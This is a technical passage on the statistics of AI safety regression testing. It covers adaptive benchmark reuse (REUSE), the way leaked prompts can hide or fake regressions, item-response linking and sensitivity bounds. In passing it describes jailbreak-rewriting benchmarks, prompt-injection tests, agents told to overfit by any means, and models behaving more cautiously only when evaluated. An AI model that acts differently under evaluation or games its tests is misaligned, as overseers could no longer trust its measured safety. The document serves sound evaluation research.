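2. In each round, the developer proposes K candidates, using any information except those items.
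3. The evaluator runs the current system and every candidate on the items and carries out one exact sign test per candidate. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better than the current system.
4. If one or more p-values are below that round's threshold, the passing candidate with the largest gain replaces the current system. Sun and colleagues call this a promotion.
5. The developer learns only the decision, not the scores or the results on any item.

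The threshold comes from counting the possible promotion histories. If there have been p promotions before round t, they could have happened in C(t − 1, p) sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates, so there are C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ possible histories. Once the developer's method, development data and starting system are fixed, each history determines which candidates the developer would propose next. So for any one history, the candidates do not depend on the hidden items, and the sign test is valid.

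REUSE divides the total error budget α among all the comparisons in all these histories. Each comparison gets

δ = α × 1/[t(t + 1)] × 1/[(p + 1)(p + 2)] ÷ [C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

The first fraction divides the budget among rounds, and the fractions for all rounds add up to 1. The second does the same for the number of promotions. The last factor divides each share equally among the possible histories and the K candidates. Adding δ over every possible comparison therefore gives at most α, so the chance of any false promotion is at most α.

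For α = 0.05 and one candidate per round, the budgets in the fifth round are:

| Promotions in the first four rounds | Possible histories | Budget per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00083 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.00002 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.00002 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.00006 |

A developer whose four previous candidates all passed thus has a budget of 0.05/(30 × 30), or about 0.00006, for the fifth. The Bonferroni threshold for ten rounds is 0.005, which is 90 times larger. With 100 discordant items, the candidate needs 64 wins to pass at the Bonferroni threshold and 70 to pass at 0.00006. REUSE requires 71 because by default it uses only half of each budget for the sign test and the other half to calculate a lower bound on the improvement.

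### The Covertype experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a conventional machine-learning task, predicting the type of forest on a plot of land from the Covertype dataset. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a prediction program. Each method ran 30 times, with different random seeds. The evaluation set had 2,000 items in one version of the experiment and 10,000 in another, and a further 50,000 examples showed whether each promotion was a real improvement. These are the results with 2,000 items:

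| Promotion rule | False promotions | All promotions | Runs with a false promotion | Final gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain | 75 | 390 | 30 of 30 | 7.04 |
| SICA-style | 72 | 370 | 30 of 30 | 6.36 |
| DGM-style | 34 | 193 | 22 of 30 | 3.89 |
| Elite | 89 | 429 | 27 of 30 | 6.72 |
| Niche-elite | 71 | 370 | 28 of 30 | 6.46 |
| McNemar at 5% | 4 | 193 | 4 of 30 | 6.45 |
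| McNemar with Bonferroni | 0 | 38 | 0 of 30 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 0 | 97 | 0 of 30 | 7.02 |

The first five rules all promote the candidate with the largest raw gain. They differ in how they choose which earlier program to modify or in what they show the language model. Between 18% and 21% of their promotions were false.

The plain McNemar test did far better, with only 4 false promotions out of 193, or 2%. This share is not comparable to the test's nominal 5% error rate, which is the fraction of candidates no better than the current system that pass anyway. The share depends on how many candidates are real improvements. If none had been, every promotion would have been false, even with an error rate of exactly 5%. The low count probably also reflects how bad many proposals were, since a clearly harmful change passes much less than 5% of the time.

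REUSE limits the chance of any false promotion during a run, so the number of runs with a false promotion is more informative. McNemar's test made false promotions in 4 of 30 runs (13%), and REUSE made none. This suggests that REUSE is better, but the evidence is not strong. The two methods used the same evaluation set for each seed, so the runs form pairs, and all four discordant pairs favour REUSE, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1/16. With 10,000 items, McNemar's test made 3 false promotions out of 243, each in a different run, and REUSE made none.

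The comparison also favours REUSE because its main version first screened the candidates on 20,000 development examples and used the evaluation set only for those that looked clearly better. In a follow-up with ten new seeds, this screening reduced the tests on the evaluation set from hundreds to about four per run, so the thresholds stayed relatively lenient. A variant that used the evaluation set in every round made only 30 promotions in 30 runs. Much of REUSE's progress therefore came from having plenty of other data for screening, and few safety teams have that many spare prompts with reliable scores.

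The hidden test still helped. In another set of ten runs, Sun and colleagues deliberately weakened the screening, and REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were no better and made 47 correct promotions. Without the hidden test, the same process made six false promotions.

### The same procedure for regressions

REUSE tests for improvements by checking whether more items became safe than would be expected if each changed item were equally likely to become safe or unsafe. Swapping the counts of newly safe and newly unsafe items gives the one-sided McNemar test for a regression. The error to limit is then a false alarm instead of a false promotion. The same proof applies, provided the developer learns only whether there was an alarm.

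The swap allows a much less strict threshold under reuse. The history in REUSE consists of promotions, which the developer hopes will be frequent, whereas the history in a regression test consists of alarms, which should be rare. Until the first alarm, only one history is possible. With the same weights as before, the threshold for the fifth release after four without an alarm is 0.00083, which is 15 times the figure for REUSE after four promotions. The evaluator can raise the threshold further by choosing other weights in advance. If the error budget is spread equally over ten releases and nine tenths of it is reserved for the history with no alarms, the threshold is 0.0045 until the first alarm. The ordinary Bonferroni threshold for ten tests is 0.005, so allowing for adaptive reuse makes the threshold only slightly stricter.

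The condition on feedback is harder to meet. Safety teams usually read the unsafe answers, work out what went wrong and change the training to prevent it. They learn far more from those answers than they would from a yes-or-no result. To keep the guarantee, a developer would need one set of prompts for diagnosing problems and another, hidden set for the release test. Publishing scores by category in a system card also breaks the condition if the people who build the next version read the scores.

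The swap also changes the effect of a strict threshold. In REUSE, a strict threshold blocks changes that have not been shown to help, but in a regression test it lets more regressions through, and several small ones may pass in a row. Sun and colleagues also give a way to compare the latest system with the first one, using a separate error budget. With the same swap, that comparison could detect a decline too gradual for any single release test to detect.

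### Evidence that reuse does little harm

Many machine-learning researchers doubt that reusing test sets matters much in practice. Their best-known evidence is a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues followed the original instructions to build new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, according to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026). But the models kept their order, and improvements on the old tests carried over to the new ones. This suggests that the new images were harder, not that years of reuse had produced false progress. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

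In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest an explanation: successful machine-learning strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, and a short description has no room for the accidental details of a test set. To check this, they had an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus develop models for eight tasks while repeatedly consulting a validation set. Another copy of the agent compressed the strategy into at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a fresh copy tried to reproduce the result from that summary and the training data. The fresh copy matched or beat the original, within a 5% tolerance, at 38 of the 41 points where the original had reached a new best score.

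They also ran the agent with feedback like REUSE's, a single bit showing whether each model had beaten the best so far. On all eight tasks, it did as well on unused data as an agent that saw full scores. They then encouraged overfitting by giving agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. This produced 38 clearly overfitted results, all of which failed the compression check. Six of the 64 other results also failed, so the check sometimes raises a false alarm.

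The experiments support the claim that an agent searching for a good general method rarely overfits to a large validation set, but the accompanying mathematical guarantee is weaker. After 50 queries and seven improvements, it limits the error in the measured score to 4.7 percentage points for a validation set of 5,000 examples. For a set of 500, a more typical size for a safety benchmark, the same formula gives about 15 points. The actual error may be much smaller, but a 15-point limit is too loose to support a release decision.

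### Close comparisons and detailed feedback

Fregonara and colleagues tested what happens when researchers tune models on the test set. They trained 36,000 models, covering eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, and chose the best of 30 settings using either a validation set or the test set. Tuning on the test set inflated the average score in all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, by between 0.08 and 2.81 points. When they tuned every model on the test set, only 2 of the 40 overtook another model. When they tuned only one model in each comparison on the test set, 18 of the 40 did.

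This agrees with the calculation for the best of ten candidates, where the bias largely cancels if the developer selects both versions on the same items, but not if only one was selected. The evidence of stable rankings is therefore reassuring only for developers who treat every release alike. A team that starts tuning on its safety benchmark halfway through a series of releases creates the one-sided comparison that went wrong in 18 of 40 cases.

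Stable rankings are also weak evidence about close comparisons. The two rank changes that remained when everyone tuned on the test set involved models only 0.14 and 0.30 points apart. Such a swap hardly matters on a leaderboard, but successive versions of one model can be just as close. Kübler and colleagues detected a loss of only 0.79 points in their model with an 8-bit cache.

Detailed feedback is a further concern because most of the reassuring evidence is about benchmarks with one overall score, while safety reports often give separate scores for hate, self-harm, weapons and so on. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that several scores can leak much more information about the items than one. If the number of criteria is fixed, the number of items needed for reliable reuse grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. But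 if developers may weight the criteria however they like, even a modest number of criteria, proportional to that logarithm, makes the requirement grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

Allouah and Duchi demonstrated the problem with attacks on four language-model benchmarks. Each submission sent every prompt to one of two existing models, chosen at random, and the attacker then combined the submissions that had done well by majority vote. The combined system took first place on the reused items without being best on unused ones in 95.2% of trials on average when the feedback covered several criteria, and in 48.5% when it was a single score. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, many more than any series of releases would, and they leave open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. An automated process that tests thousands of small changes against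 a safety benchmark with category scores would be much closer to their setting.

The evidence suggests that a simple correction for the number of tests is enough for a developer with a few releases a year, a large benchmark and the same selection process each time. A stricter scheme like REUSE makes more sense when the benchmark is small, there are many candidates, or software agents use the results to decide what to try next.

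All these corrections assume that the items were a fresh sample when the process began. The first formal assumption in REUSE is that the evaluation items are independent of the starting system, the development data and any randomness in how the developer proposes candidates. Bertran and colleagues rely on a similar condition, and they warn that their limits on feedback do not cover information that a model memorised from validation data during its original training. If benchmark items have leaked into the old version's training data, the starting system depends on them before the first test. A stricter threshold cannot correct for this, because it accounts only for what the developer learns from the test decisions.

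## The view that leaked prompts must be replaced

Supporters of this view hold that once benchmark prompts have leaked, the evaluator should discard them and test both versions on new ones. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* that a model trained on a benchmark may recall it, so its score no longer shows how it handles unfamiliar questions. They are writing about accuracy, whereas in a safety regression test the damage depends on which version was trained on the leaked prompts.

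The damage is easy to calculate if the leaked items are a random share λ of the benchmark and a version exposed to an item always answers it safely. Real leaks don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation can be adjusted for them.

### Only the new version is exposed

Suppose the old version fails on 10% of requests in the population and the new version fails on 15%. Both versions fail on 7%, the new version alone fails on 8%, and the old version alone fails on 3%. On 1,000 clean items, the expected counts are b = 80 failures by the new version alone and c = 30 by the old version alone, and the McNemar test almost always detects the regression.

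Suppose a third of the items leaked into the new version's training data. The 667 clean items give b = 53 and c = 20 on average. The new version never fails on the 333 leaked items, so they add nothing to b. The old version fails 10% of them, and each of these failures counts as newly safe, which adds 33 to c. Both counts are now about 53, so the data show no net change, and a test at the 5% level raises an alarm only about 4% of the time.

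The general rule follows from the fact that b − c is always the new version's failures minus the old version's. If the failure rates in the population are g₁ for the old version and g₂ for the new one, then on n items the expected difference is

n[(1 − λ)g₂ − g₁]

This is zero when

λ = 1 − g₁/g₂

For a rise from 10% to 15%, the break-even share is 1 − 10/15, or one third. A leak of 17% hides a rise from 10% to 12%, and a leak of 9% hides a rise from 10% to 11%. The break-even share depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a leak of one third also hides a rise from 1% to 1.5%.

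The formula does not depend on the number of items, so a larger benchmark doesn't help. If the leaked share is above break-even, the new version looks safer, and adding items makes this false improvement more convincing. If half of the 1,000 items had leaked, the expected counts would be b = 40 and c = 65.

If exposure prevents only half of the failures on leaked items, the leak has to be twice as large to have the same effect. But a leak that is not random can hide a regression with far fewer items. In the example, a leak hides the regression by removing 50 of the new version's 150 expected failures, which takes 333 items if the leak is random. A developer who trains the new version on prompts that the old one failed could remove the same number with 50 items, or 5% of the benchmark, if the new version would otherwise have failed them all.

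Developers sometimes disclose that they test on data close to what they trained on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives results for two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. OpenAI explains that both tests are splits of its training data and therefore don't show how well the model handles new attacks. GPT-5.4 did better than its predecessor on one test and slightly worse on the other. Neither difference is good evidence of how the two models compare on new attacks, particularly if they trained on different amounts of this data.

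### Only the old version is exposed

The opposite case can arise when a developer discovers that the benchmark was in its training data and filters it out before training the next version. Suppose both versions fail 10% of requests in the population, so there is no regression. On clean items, 3% are newly unsafe and 3% are newly safe. The benchmark has 1,000 items, 200 of which leaked to the old version.

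The 800 clean items give an average of 24 changes in each direction. On the 200 leaked items, the old version never fails and the new version fails 20. The expected totals are therefore b = 44 newly unsafe items and c = 24 newly safe ones, and a test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm about three times in four. The new version does have a worse average on these 1,000 items, but the alarm is false because the new version is no worse on the requests that the items are supposed to represent.

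A stricter threshold of about 0.003% would bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%, but the evaluator could calculate that threshold only by knowing the size and effect of the leak. A larger benchmark would need an even stricter one. At 10,000 items, the original test would raise a false alarm nearly every time.

### Both versions are equally exposed

Defenders of the ordinary paired test are right in this case, because the leaked items are all concordant. The expected counts shrink to (1 − λ)nu newly unsafe and (1 − λ)ns newly safe items, and the false-alarm rate holds.

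Keeping leaked prompts lowers the test's power, because the test works as if the benchmark had only (1 − λ)n items. In the earlier example of 500 items with 5% discordant, the chance of detecting a 2-point rise in the failure rate was 64%. It falls to 50% if a third of the items have leaked to both versions and to 41% if half have. Leakage also makes a regression look smaller, so a 2-point rise shows up as 1 point when half the items have leaked.

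The table below gives the chance, calculated with a normal approximation, that an exact one-sided McNemar test at the 5% level indicates a regression on 1,000 items. The failure rate rises from 10% to 15% in the case with a real regression and is 10% for both versions in the case without one.

| Share of items leaked | Real regression, only new version exposed | No regression, only old version exposed | Real regression, both exposed |
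|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99% | 4% | over 99% |
| 10% | 95% | 30% | over 99% |
| 20% | 57% | 75% | 99% |
| One third | 4% | 98% | 98% |
| Half | under 1% | over 99% | 95% |

A leak to both versions does little harm to a test of this size, but a leak of the same size to only one version can make the result almost useless. How often versions differ in exposure is disputed, as discussed later. An evaluator who doesn't know which column applies cannot interpret the result.

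### Why the general bound on false alarms does not help

A general bound based on total variation distance limits how far a failure of exchangeability can raise the false-alarm rate. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same data.

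Take the table of scores and make a relabelled copy, tossing a coin for each item to decide whether to swap the two versions' labels. Exchangeability holds for the copy, because further swaps cannot change its distribution. So in the copy, p ≤ α happens with probability at most α. In the original table, the same event can be more likely only by as much as the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions. Therefore

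P(p ≤ α) ≤ α + TV(scores, relabelled copy)

*Group Permutation Testing in Linear Model* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) proves a bound of this form for a permutation test in regression. The bound is the nominal rate plus the average distance between the noise and its permuted versions. *Monte Carlo testing* (Barber and Ramdas, 2026) proves a related bound for tests that compare the data with simulated copies.

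In the example where 20% of the items leaked to the old version, a randomly chosen item is newly unsafe with probability 4.4% and newly safe with probability 2.4%. In the relabelled copy, both probabilities are 3.4%. The distance for one item is therefore only 0.01, but small differences accumulate over many items. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) points out that no general formula converts the distance for one item into the distance for many, even approximately. In this case, though, a normal approximation works well, and it gives a distance of about 0.30 for 100 items and 0.78 for 1,000.

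At 1,000 items, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 5% + 78% = 83%. The actual rate is about 75%, so the bound is correct, but it is too high to be useful. With 5,000 items, it exceeds 100%. For the bound to fall to 10% on a 1,000-item benchmark, the leak could include only about ten items. The bound also covers only false alarms, not regressions hidden by a leak to the new version.

### Fresh items and a rerun of the old version

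The remedy is to run both versions on items that neither has seen. Running only the new version on the new items and comparing its score with the old version's published score would lose the benefit of pairing, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of items would look like a difference in safety.

The fresh set can be much smaller than the leaked one. With 300 new items and the rise from 10% to 15%, the expected counts are b = 24 and c = 9. The variance of D is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075, so the standard error of the mean difference is

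√(0.1075/300) = 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. The regression of 5 points is 2.6 times as large, and the exact test detects it about 80% of the time. On 1,000 items of which a third had leaked to the new version, the chance was 4%.

Detecting smaller regressions takes many more items. If 3% of items are still newly safe, a test needs about 1,300 fresh items to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 12%, and about 4,400 for a rise from 10% to 11%. Writing and checking that many prompts for every release would be expensive, which is the main practical reason to look for a way to keep some of the old ones.

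User conversations can supply realistic new prompts, but unsafe answers to them are rare. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI had it write a new final answer to each of a set of recent deidentified conversations with GPT-5.2, then used automatic labels to estimate how often the answers broke its policies. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4's answers would comply with its harassment policy. At that rate, 300 conversations would contain an average of 0.14 violations, so a test for regression would need a very large sample or a way to pick out the risky conversations.

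The choice of replacement prompts can favour the new version, as it does in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks. OpenAI says it built another of its sets, also from production data, around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. In the extreme case, if the evaluator keeps only prompts that the old version failed and reuses those answers, b must be zero and the test can never detect a regression. Fresh prompts need to be new to both versions, and the evaluator should choose them without looking at either version's answers.

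An evaluator can also write a large set once and keep it private. Al-Lawati and colleagues accept that this prevents leaks, but they worry that it makes results harder for outsiders to verify. They think that constantly renewing benchmarks takes a lot of work and makes progress harder to follow. They propose publishing a benchmark in an encoded form that a model can answer but cannot usefully learn from. The benchmark's creators would release some of the intermediate values that a reference model computes when reading a prompt, instead of the prompt's text, and evaluators would translate these values for other models. The translated prompt should give approximately the same output as the original. This may not be accurate enough for comparing two similar versions, because an error in translation could turn a refusal into an answer or the reverse.

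### Ways to renew a safety benchmark

Two projects have automated much of the writing of new safety items. Naphade's *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) updates a 2024 benchmark organised around the risks named in government regulations and company policies. Software searches for new regulations and matches them to existing risk categories or proposes new categories. One language model then writes candidate prompts for each category, a second criticises them, and people can review the results. The first update rewrote all the old prompts and increased the number of categories from 314 to 335. The aim was to keep up with changing laws and better-defended models, not to deal with leaks, but the process produces new wording each time it runs.

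Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, start from 200 harmful requests in the public benchmark HarmBench. They use existing programs to rewrite each request in many ways to get around refusals, test the rewrites on four small development models, and keep a set of prompts that worked on several of these models. Repeating the process produces a new set, which they expect to reduce problems with leaks and with benchmarks becoming too easy. To check that the results were stable, they rebuilt the benchmark without any prompts from the first set and ranked ten models on both versions. The rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.82, meaning 4 of the 45 pairs of models switched order.

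That is good agreement for a ranking of ten varied models, but it is less reassuring for two successive versions of one model, which may be close enough to swap places. A balanced selection of prompts also distinguished models better than the hardest prompts did. When Zhang and colleagues chose prompts only for their success on the development models, the models under evaluation failed an average of 82% of them, and 71% of model pairs had confidence intervals that did not overlap. When they balanced the selection across the 200 requests, the average failure rate was lower, at 73%, but 84% of pairs had non-overlapping intervals.

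The reworded prompts in a rebuilt set also still come from the same 200 public requests. If a version has learned to refuse those requests in any wording, the rebuilt set gives it the same advantage as the old one. An evaluator worried about leaks would therefore need to replace the requests as well as their wording. A set of 500 prompts from 200 requests also contains several variants of some requests, whose results may be correlated.

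### Retired versions, difficulty and trends

When a developer tests a release, the immediate predecessor is usually still in service and can be run on the replacement prompts. The most obvious objection to replacement, that the old version may no longer be available, is therefore rarely a problem. Anthropic introduced a new set of multi-turn conversations about election integrity with Claude Opus 5 and also ran Opus 4.8 on it, finding fewer failed and borderline responses from the new model. OpenAI replaced its jailbreak benchmark before releasing GPT-5.4 and ran GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on the new benchmark for comparison. Neither company gives leaks as its reason, but both cases show that replacing items and rerunning the predecessor is feasible.

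Outside researchers are in a weaker position because they lose access when a company withdraws a model, and even a model that is still available may have changed. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models, so they may differ from those published at launch. The figures are therefore suitable for checking whether an update would make things worse for current users, but not whether the new model is worse than the earlier model as first released.

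Another objection is that new items may be harder or easier than the old ones. Naphade ran 14 models on the English prompts of both the 2024 benchmark and its successor, with the same automatic judge. The average safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.06 lower on the new prompts, but the change varied widely between models:

| Model | 2024 prompts | New prompts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −0.20 |
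| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +0.03 |

DeepSeek V3.2 would appear to have lost 0.20 if an evaluator compared its old score with the same model's score on the new prompts. Subtracting the average change of 0.06 would still leave an apparent loss of 0.14. Rerunning the old version on the new prompts avoids this error because both versions are then tested on the same items. The choice of items can still affect which model looks safer. Kimi K2 scored 0.08 above Qwen3-235B on the 2024 prompts and 0.05 below it on the new ones. The new prompts may be harder, and more so for some models than others, or some models may have had an unfair advantage on the older, public prompts. These scores cannot distinguish the two explanations. The new set also includes categories that the old one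 lacked, so part of the change may come from the topics.

The third objection is that changing the items breaks the trend over time. A drop in the failure rate from 12% on one set to 9% on the next is not evidence of progress if the sets differ in difficulty. One solution is to run each version and its predecessor on the same fresh set and add up the paired differences from release to release, but the errors also accumulate. If each comparison has a standard error of 1.9 points and uses independently chosen items, the total change over ten releases has a standard error of 1.9 × √10, or 6.0 points. This method can detect a large total change but would miss a slow decline of a few points. Adding the differences also assumes that a 1-point change means the same on each set, which is doubtful if one set is much harder than another.

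### Linking old and new items

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a way to compare models that have answered different items. Instead of using the share of items a model passes, it estimates how safe the model is and how difficult each item is. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, applied it to eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. They use the formula

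P(safe answer) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − d)])

where θ is the model's ability, here meaning its tendency to give the answers that the benchmark rewards. The item's difficulty, d, is the ability at which a model has an even chance of passing. Its discrimination, a, determines how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. The estimated ability stays on a common scale when models answer different subsets of the items.

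Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this property to shorten benchmarks, not to replace leaked items, but educational testers use it to link old and new versions of an exam. An evaluator could do the same:

1. Use the saved answers of many models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the old items, and the ability of the retired version.
2. Combine the new items with some of the old ones, called linking items, and run the current models on the combined set.
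3. Estimate the current models' abilities from the linking items, whose difficulties are already known, and use these abilities to work out the difficulties of the new items.
4. Compare the new version's ability, estimated from all its answers, with the retired version's.

The method requires linking items to be equally difficult for all models of the same ability, and a leak breaks that condition. Suppose every item has a = 1 and d = 0, and that without leaks the old version fails 10% of items and the new version fails 15%. Their abilities are ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 and ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, a true drop of about 0.46. If a third of the linking items have leaked to the new version and it passes all of those, it fails only 10% of the linking items overall, so its ability appears to be 2.20, the same as the old version's. It still fails 15% of the new items. If it is the only model connecting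 the two sets, step 3 assigns the new items a difficulty of 0.46 instead of 0, and the regression appears as a harder set of items.

Linking the two sets through several models would help if most of them had not seen the old items. Based on the changes in Naphade's table, an evaluator who used only Llama 3.3 70B for the link would conclude that the new prompts were slightly easier, while one who used only DeepSeek V3.2 would conclude that they were much harder.

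The theory also provides a check for unusual patterns of answers, such as failing easy items while passing difficult ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested it on models instructed to be especially cautious when they were being evaluated. At a 10% false-positive rate, the check caught at least 80% of runs in which the model was cautious only on certain items, but 35% of runs in which it was cautious on all items. A leak of certain items might produce a similar pattern, but they did not test this. If the leaked items were a random mix of easy and hard ones, the pattern could be difficult to detect.

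Even without a leak, the link may be too imprecise for a release decision. For models left out of the fitting, 25 carefully chosen items predicted the score for refusal strictness, one of three abilities the study identified, with a typical error of 0.047. That is nearly as large as the 5-point regression in the earlier example. A single safety scale would also work poorly, since it explained only 47% of the variation between models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, while three scales explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless ones on another benchmark, so old and new items need to measure the same kind of behaviour.

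The safest linking items are those that the evaluator has always kept private and for which it saved the retired version's answers. With enough of these, though, the evaluator can run the new version on them and compare the two sets of answers directly with the McNemar test, without estimating item difficulty.

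## The view that leaked prompts can be kept if the leak is bounded

New benchmark items can be expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written questions, cost more than $120,000, or about $270 per question. An evaluator can avoid some of this cost by keeping the old items and calculating how large a leak would have to be to overturn the result. If only a very large leak could have produced an apparent regression, and the developer has good reason to think the leak was small, the regression is probably real.

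### Replacing the fair coin with a biased one

The method comes from observational studies, where researchers don't assign the treatment. A common design pairs each treated person with a similar untreated one. If a coin toss had decided which of the two got the treatment, McNemar's test would be valid. Without a coin toss, some unmeasured trait may have made one member of the pair more likely both to get the treatment and to have the outcome.

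In 1987 Paul Rosenbaum proposed putting a limit on this bias. In his model, the odds that one member of a pair got the treatment rather than the other are at most Γ (gamma) to 1. Γ = 1 means that a fair coin decided which member was treated. The researcher recalculates the p-value for larger and larger values of Γ and reports the largest one at which the result is still significant. Hasegawa and Small (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data*, give the classic example of Rosenbaum's finding that the link between heavy smoking and death from lung cancer remained significant up to a Γ of about 6. A hidden trait could explain the link only if it multiplied the odds of smoking by about six and predicted lung cancer almost perfectly.

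When the method is applied to model versions, the pair is the two results for one item, and the hidden bias is a leak that reached one version more than the other. If a discordant item may have leaked to the old version, the odds that it is newly unsafe could be as high as Γ to 1 instead of even. The largest p-value consistent with that limit is

p(Γ) = P(B ≥ b)

where B is the number of heads in b + c tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability Γ/(1 + Γ). For 60 newly unsafe items and 30 newly safe ones, this gives:

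| Γ | Chance of heads | Largest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.013 |
| 1.35 | 0.57 | 0.047 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 1.83 | 0.65 | 0.39 |

The result stops being significant at the 5% level just above Γ = 1.35. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) calls this turning point the "sensitivity value". A value of 1.35 is not high, even though the original p-value of 0.001 looks convincing. *Complex Discontinuity Designs Using Covariates* (2020) reports a similar value, 1.34, for its finding that Chilean pupils who repeat a grade are less likely to repeat another later.

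### Converting a leak into a value of Γ

A leak can shift the odds on particular items without limit, rather than slightly on every item. If an item leaked to the old version, which therefore always answers it safely, the two versions can differ on that item only when the new version is unsafe, so the odds that a difference is a regression are infinite. Under a strict reading of Rosenbaum's limit, even one such item would make Γ infinite, and no result could remain significant.

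Hasegawa and Small faced the same problem in a study that compared drivers' phone use just before a crash with their phone use in an earlier period. Some drivers had not been driving in the earlier period and might have used a landline then, so for them any mobile call was bound to fall just before the crash. Hasegawa and Small proved that, for McNemar's test, Γ can describe the average bias over the discordant pairs instead of the worst bias. The researcher averages the probabilities and then converts the result to odds. In a survey, 65% of drivers said they had been driving at the same time on the previous day. If a call was equally likely to fall in either period for these drivers, and certain to fall just before the crash for the other 35%, the average probability is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675, or odds of 2.1 to 1. The link between phone use and crashes held for Γ up to at least 2.4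 in all four versions of the comparison, so this bias could not explain it.

The same calculation works for a leak. In the earlier example, where 20% of 1,000 items had leaked to the old version and there was no regression, the expected counts were 44 newly unsafe and 24 newly safe items. Of these 68 items, 48 are clean and equally likely to have changed in either direction, while 20 are newly unsafe only because of the leak. The average probability that a changed item is newly unsafe is (24 + 20)/68 = 0.65, so Γ = 44/24, or about 1.8. The result of 60 against 30 would not be significant after allowing for a leak of this size.

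An evaluator who can bound the number of affected items has a simpler option. Hasegawa and Small describe a method, which Rosenbaum proved valid, that deletes that many of the pairs that count most against the null hypothesis and tests the rest. Deleting 14 of the 60 newly unsafe items leaves 46 against 30, which is still significant (p = 0.04). Deleting 15 gives p = 0.053. The 20% leak would account for about 20 such items, so the result is not significant under this method either. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) extends the idea by bounding the bias in most pairs and leaving it unbounded in the rest.

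A leak to the new version can hide a regression. In the earlier example, a third of the items had leaked, and the expected counts were 53 newly unsafe items and 53 newly safe ones. If the leak had made newly safe items 1.4 times as likely as newly unsafe ones when the versions were equally safe, this equal split would be significant evidence of a regression. A developer who cannot rule out a bias that large therefore cannot treat an equal split as reassuring. The bias in the example was much larger, since with no regression the leak would have produced about 53 newly safe items and 20 newly unsafe ones, or odds of 2.7 to 1.

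### Regressions that no sample can establish

More items reduce random error but not the bias the evaluator has to allow for. Howard and Pimentel (2019), in *The uniform general signed rank test and its design sensitivity*, explain this using design sensitivity, the value of Γ above which a test has almost no chance of detecting a given effect, however large the sample. Wilson (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes*, compares the role of design sensitivity in observational studies to that of a power calculation in an experiment.

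If there is no leak, the design sensitivity of the paired sign test is the true odds that a discordant item is newly unsafe. A rise in the failure rate from 10% to 15%, with 8% of items newly unsafe and 3% newly safe, has a design sensitivity of 8/3, or about 2.7. A rise from 10% to 12%, with 5% newly unsafe and 3% newly safe, has a design sensitivity of about 1.7. An evaluator who has to allow for a Γ of 1.8 could establish the larger regression with enough items, but could not establish the smaller one however many items are used. Sensitivity analysis therefore suits large regressions better than the small ones that separate many successive releases.

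### The bound for graded scores

For the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the worst case is that each difference is positive with probability ρ = Γ/(1 + Γ), independently of the others. With n items and no ties or zeros, the sum of the positive ranks then has

mean = ρ × n(n + 1)/2

variance = ρ(1 − ρ) × n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6

With a large sample, the evaluator compares the observed sum with a normal distribution that has this mean and variance. With a small one, the evaluator can add up the probabilities of the sign patterns. The eight-item example had seven patterns at least as extreme as the observed one: one with no negative ranks, four with one and two with two. The largest p-value is therefore

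ρ⁸ + 4ρ⁷(1 − ρ) + 2ρ⁶(1 − ρ)²

This is 0.027 at Γ = 1 and just under 0.05 at Γ = 1.25. The sign-flip permutation test has a similar bound, which the evaluator gets by drawing each sign from the biased coin.

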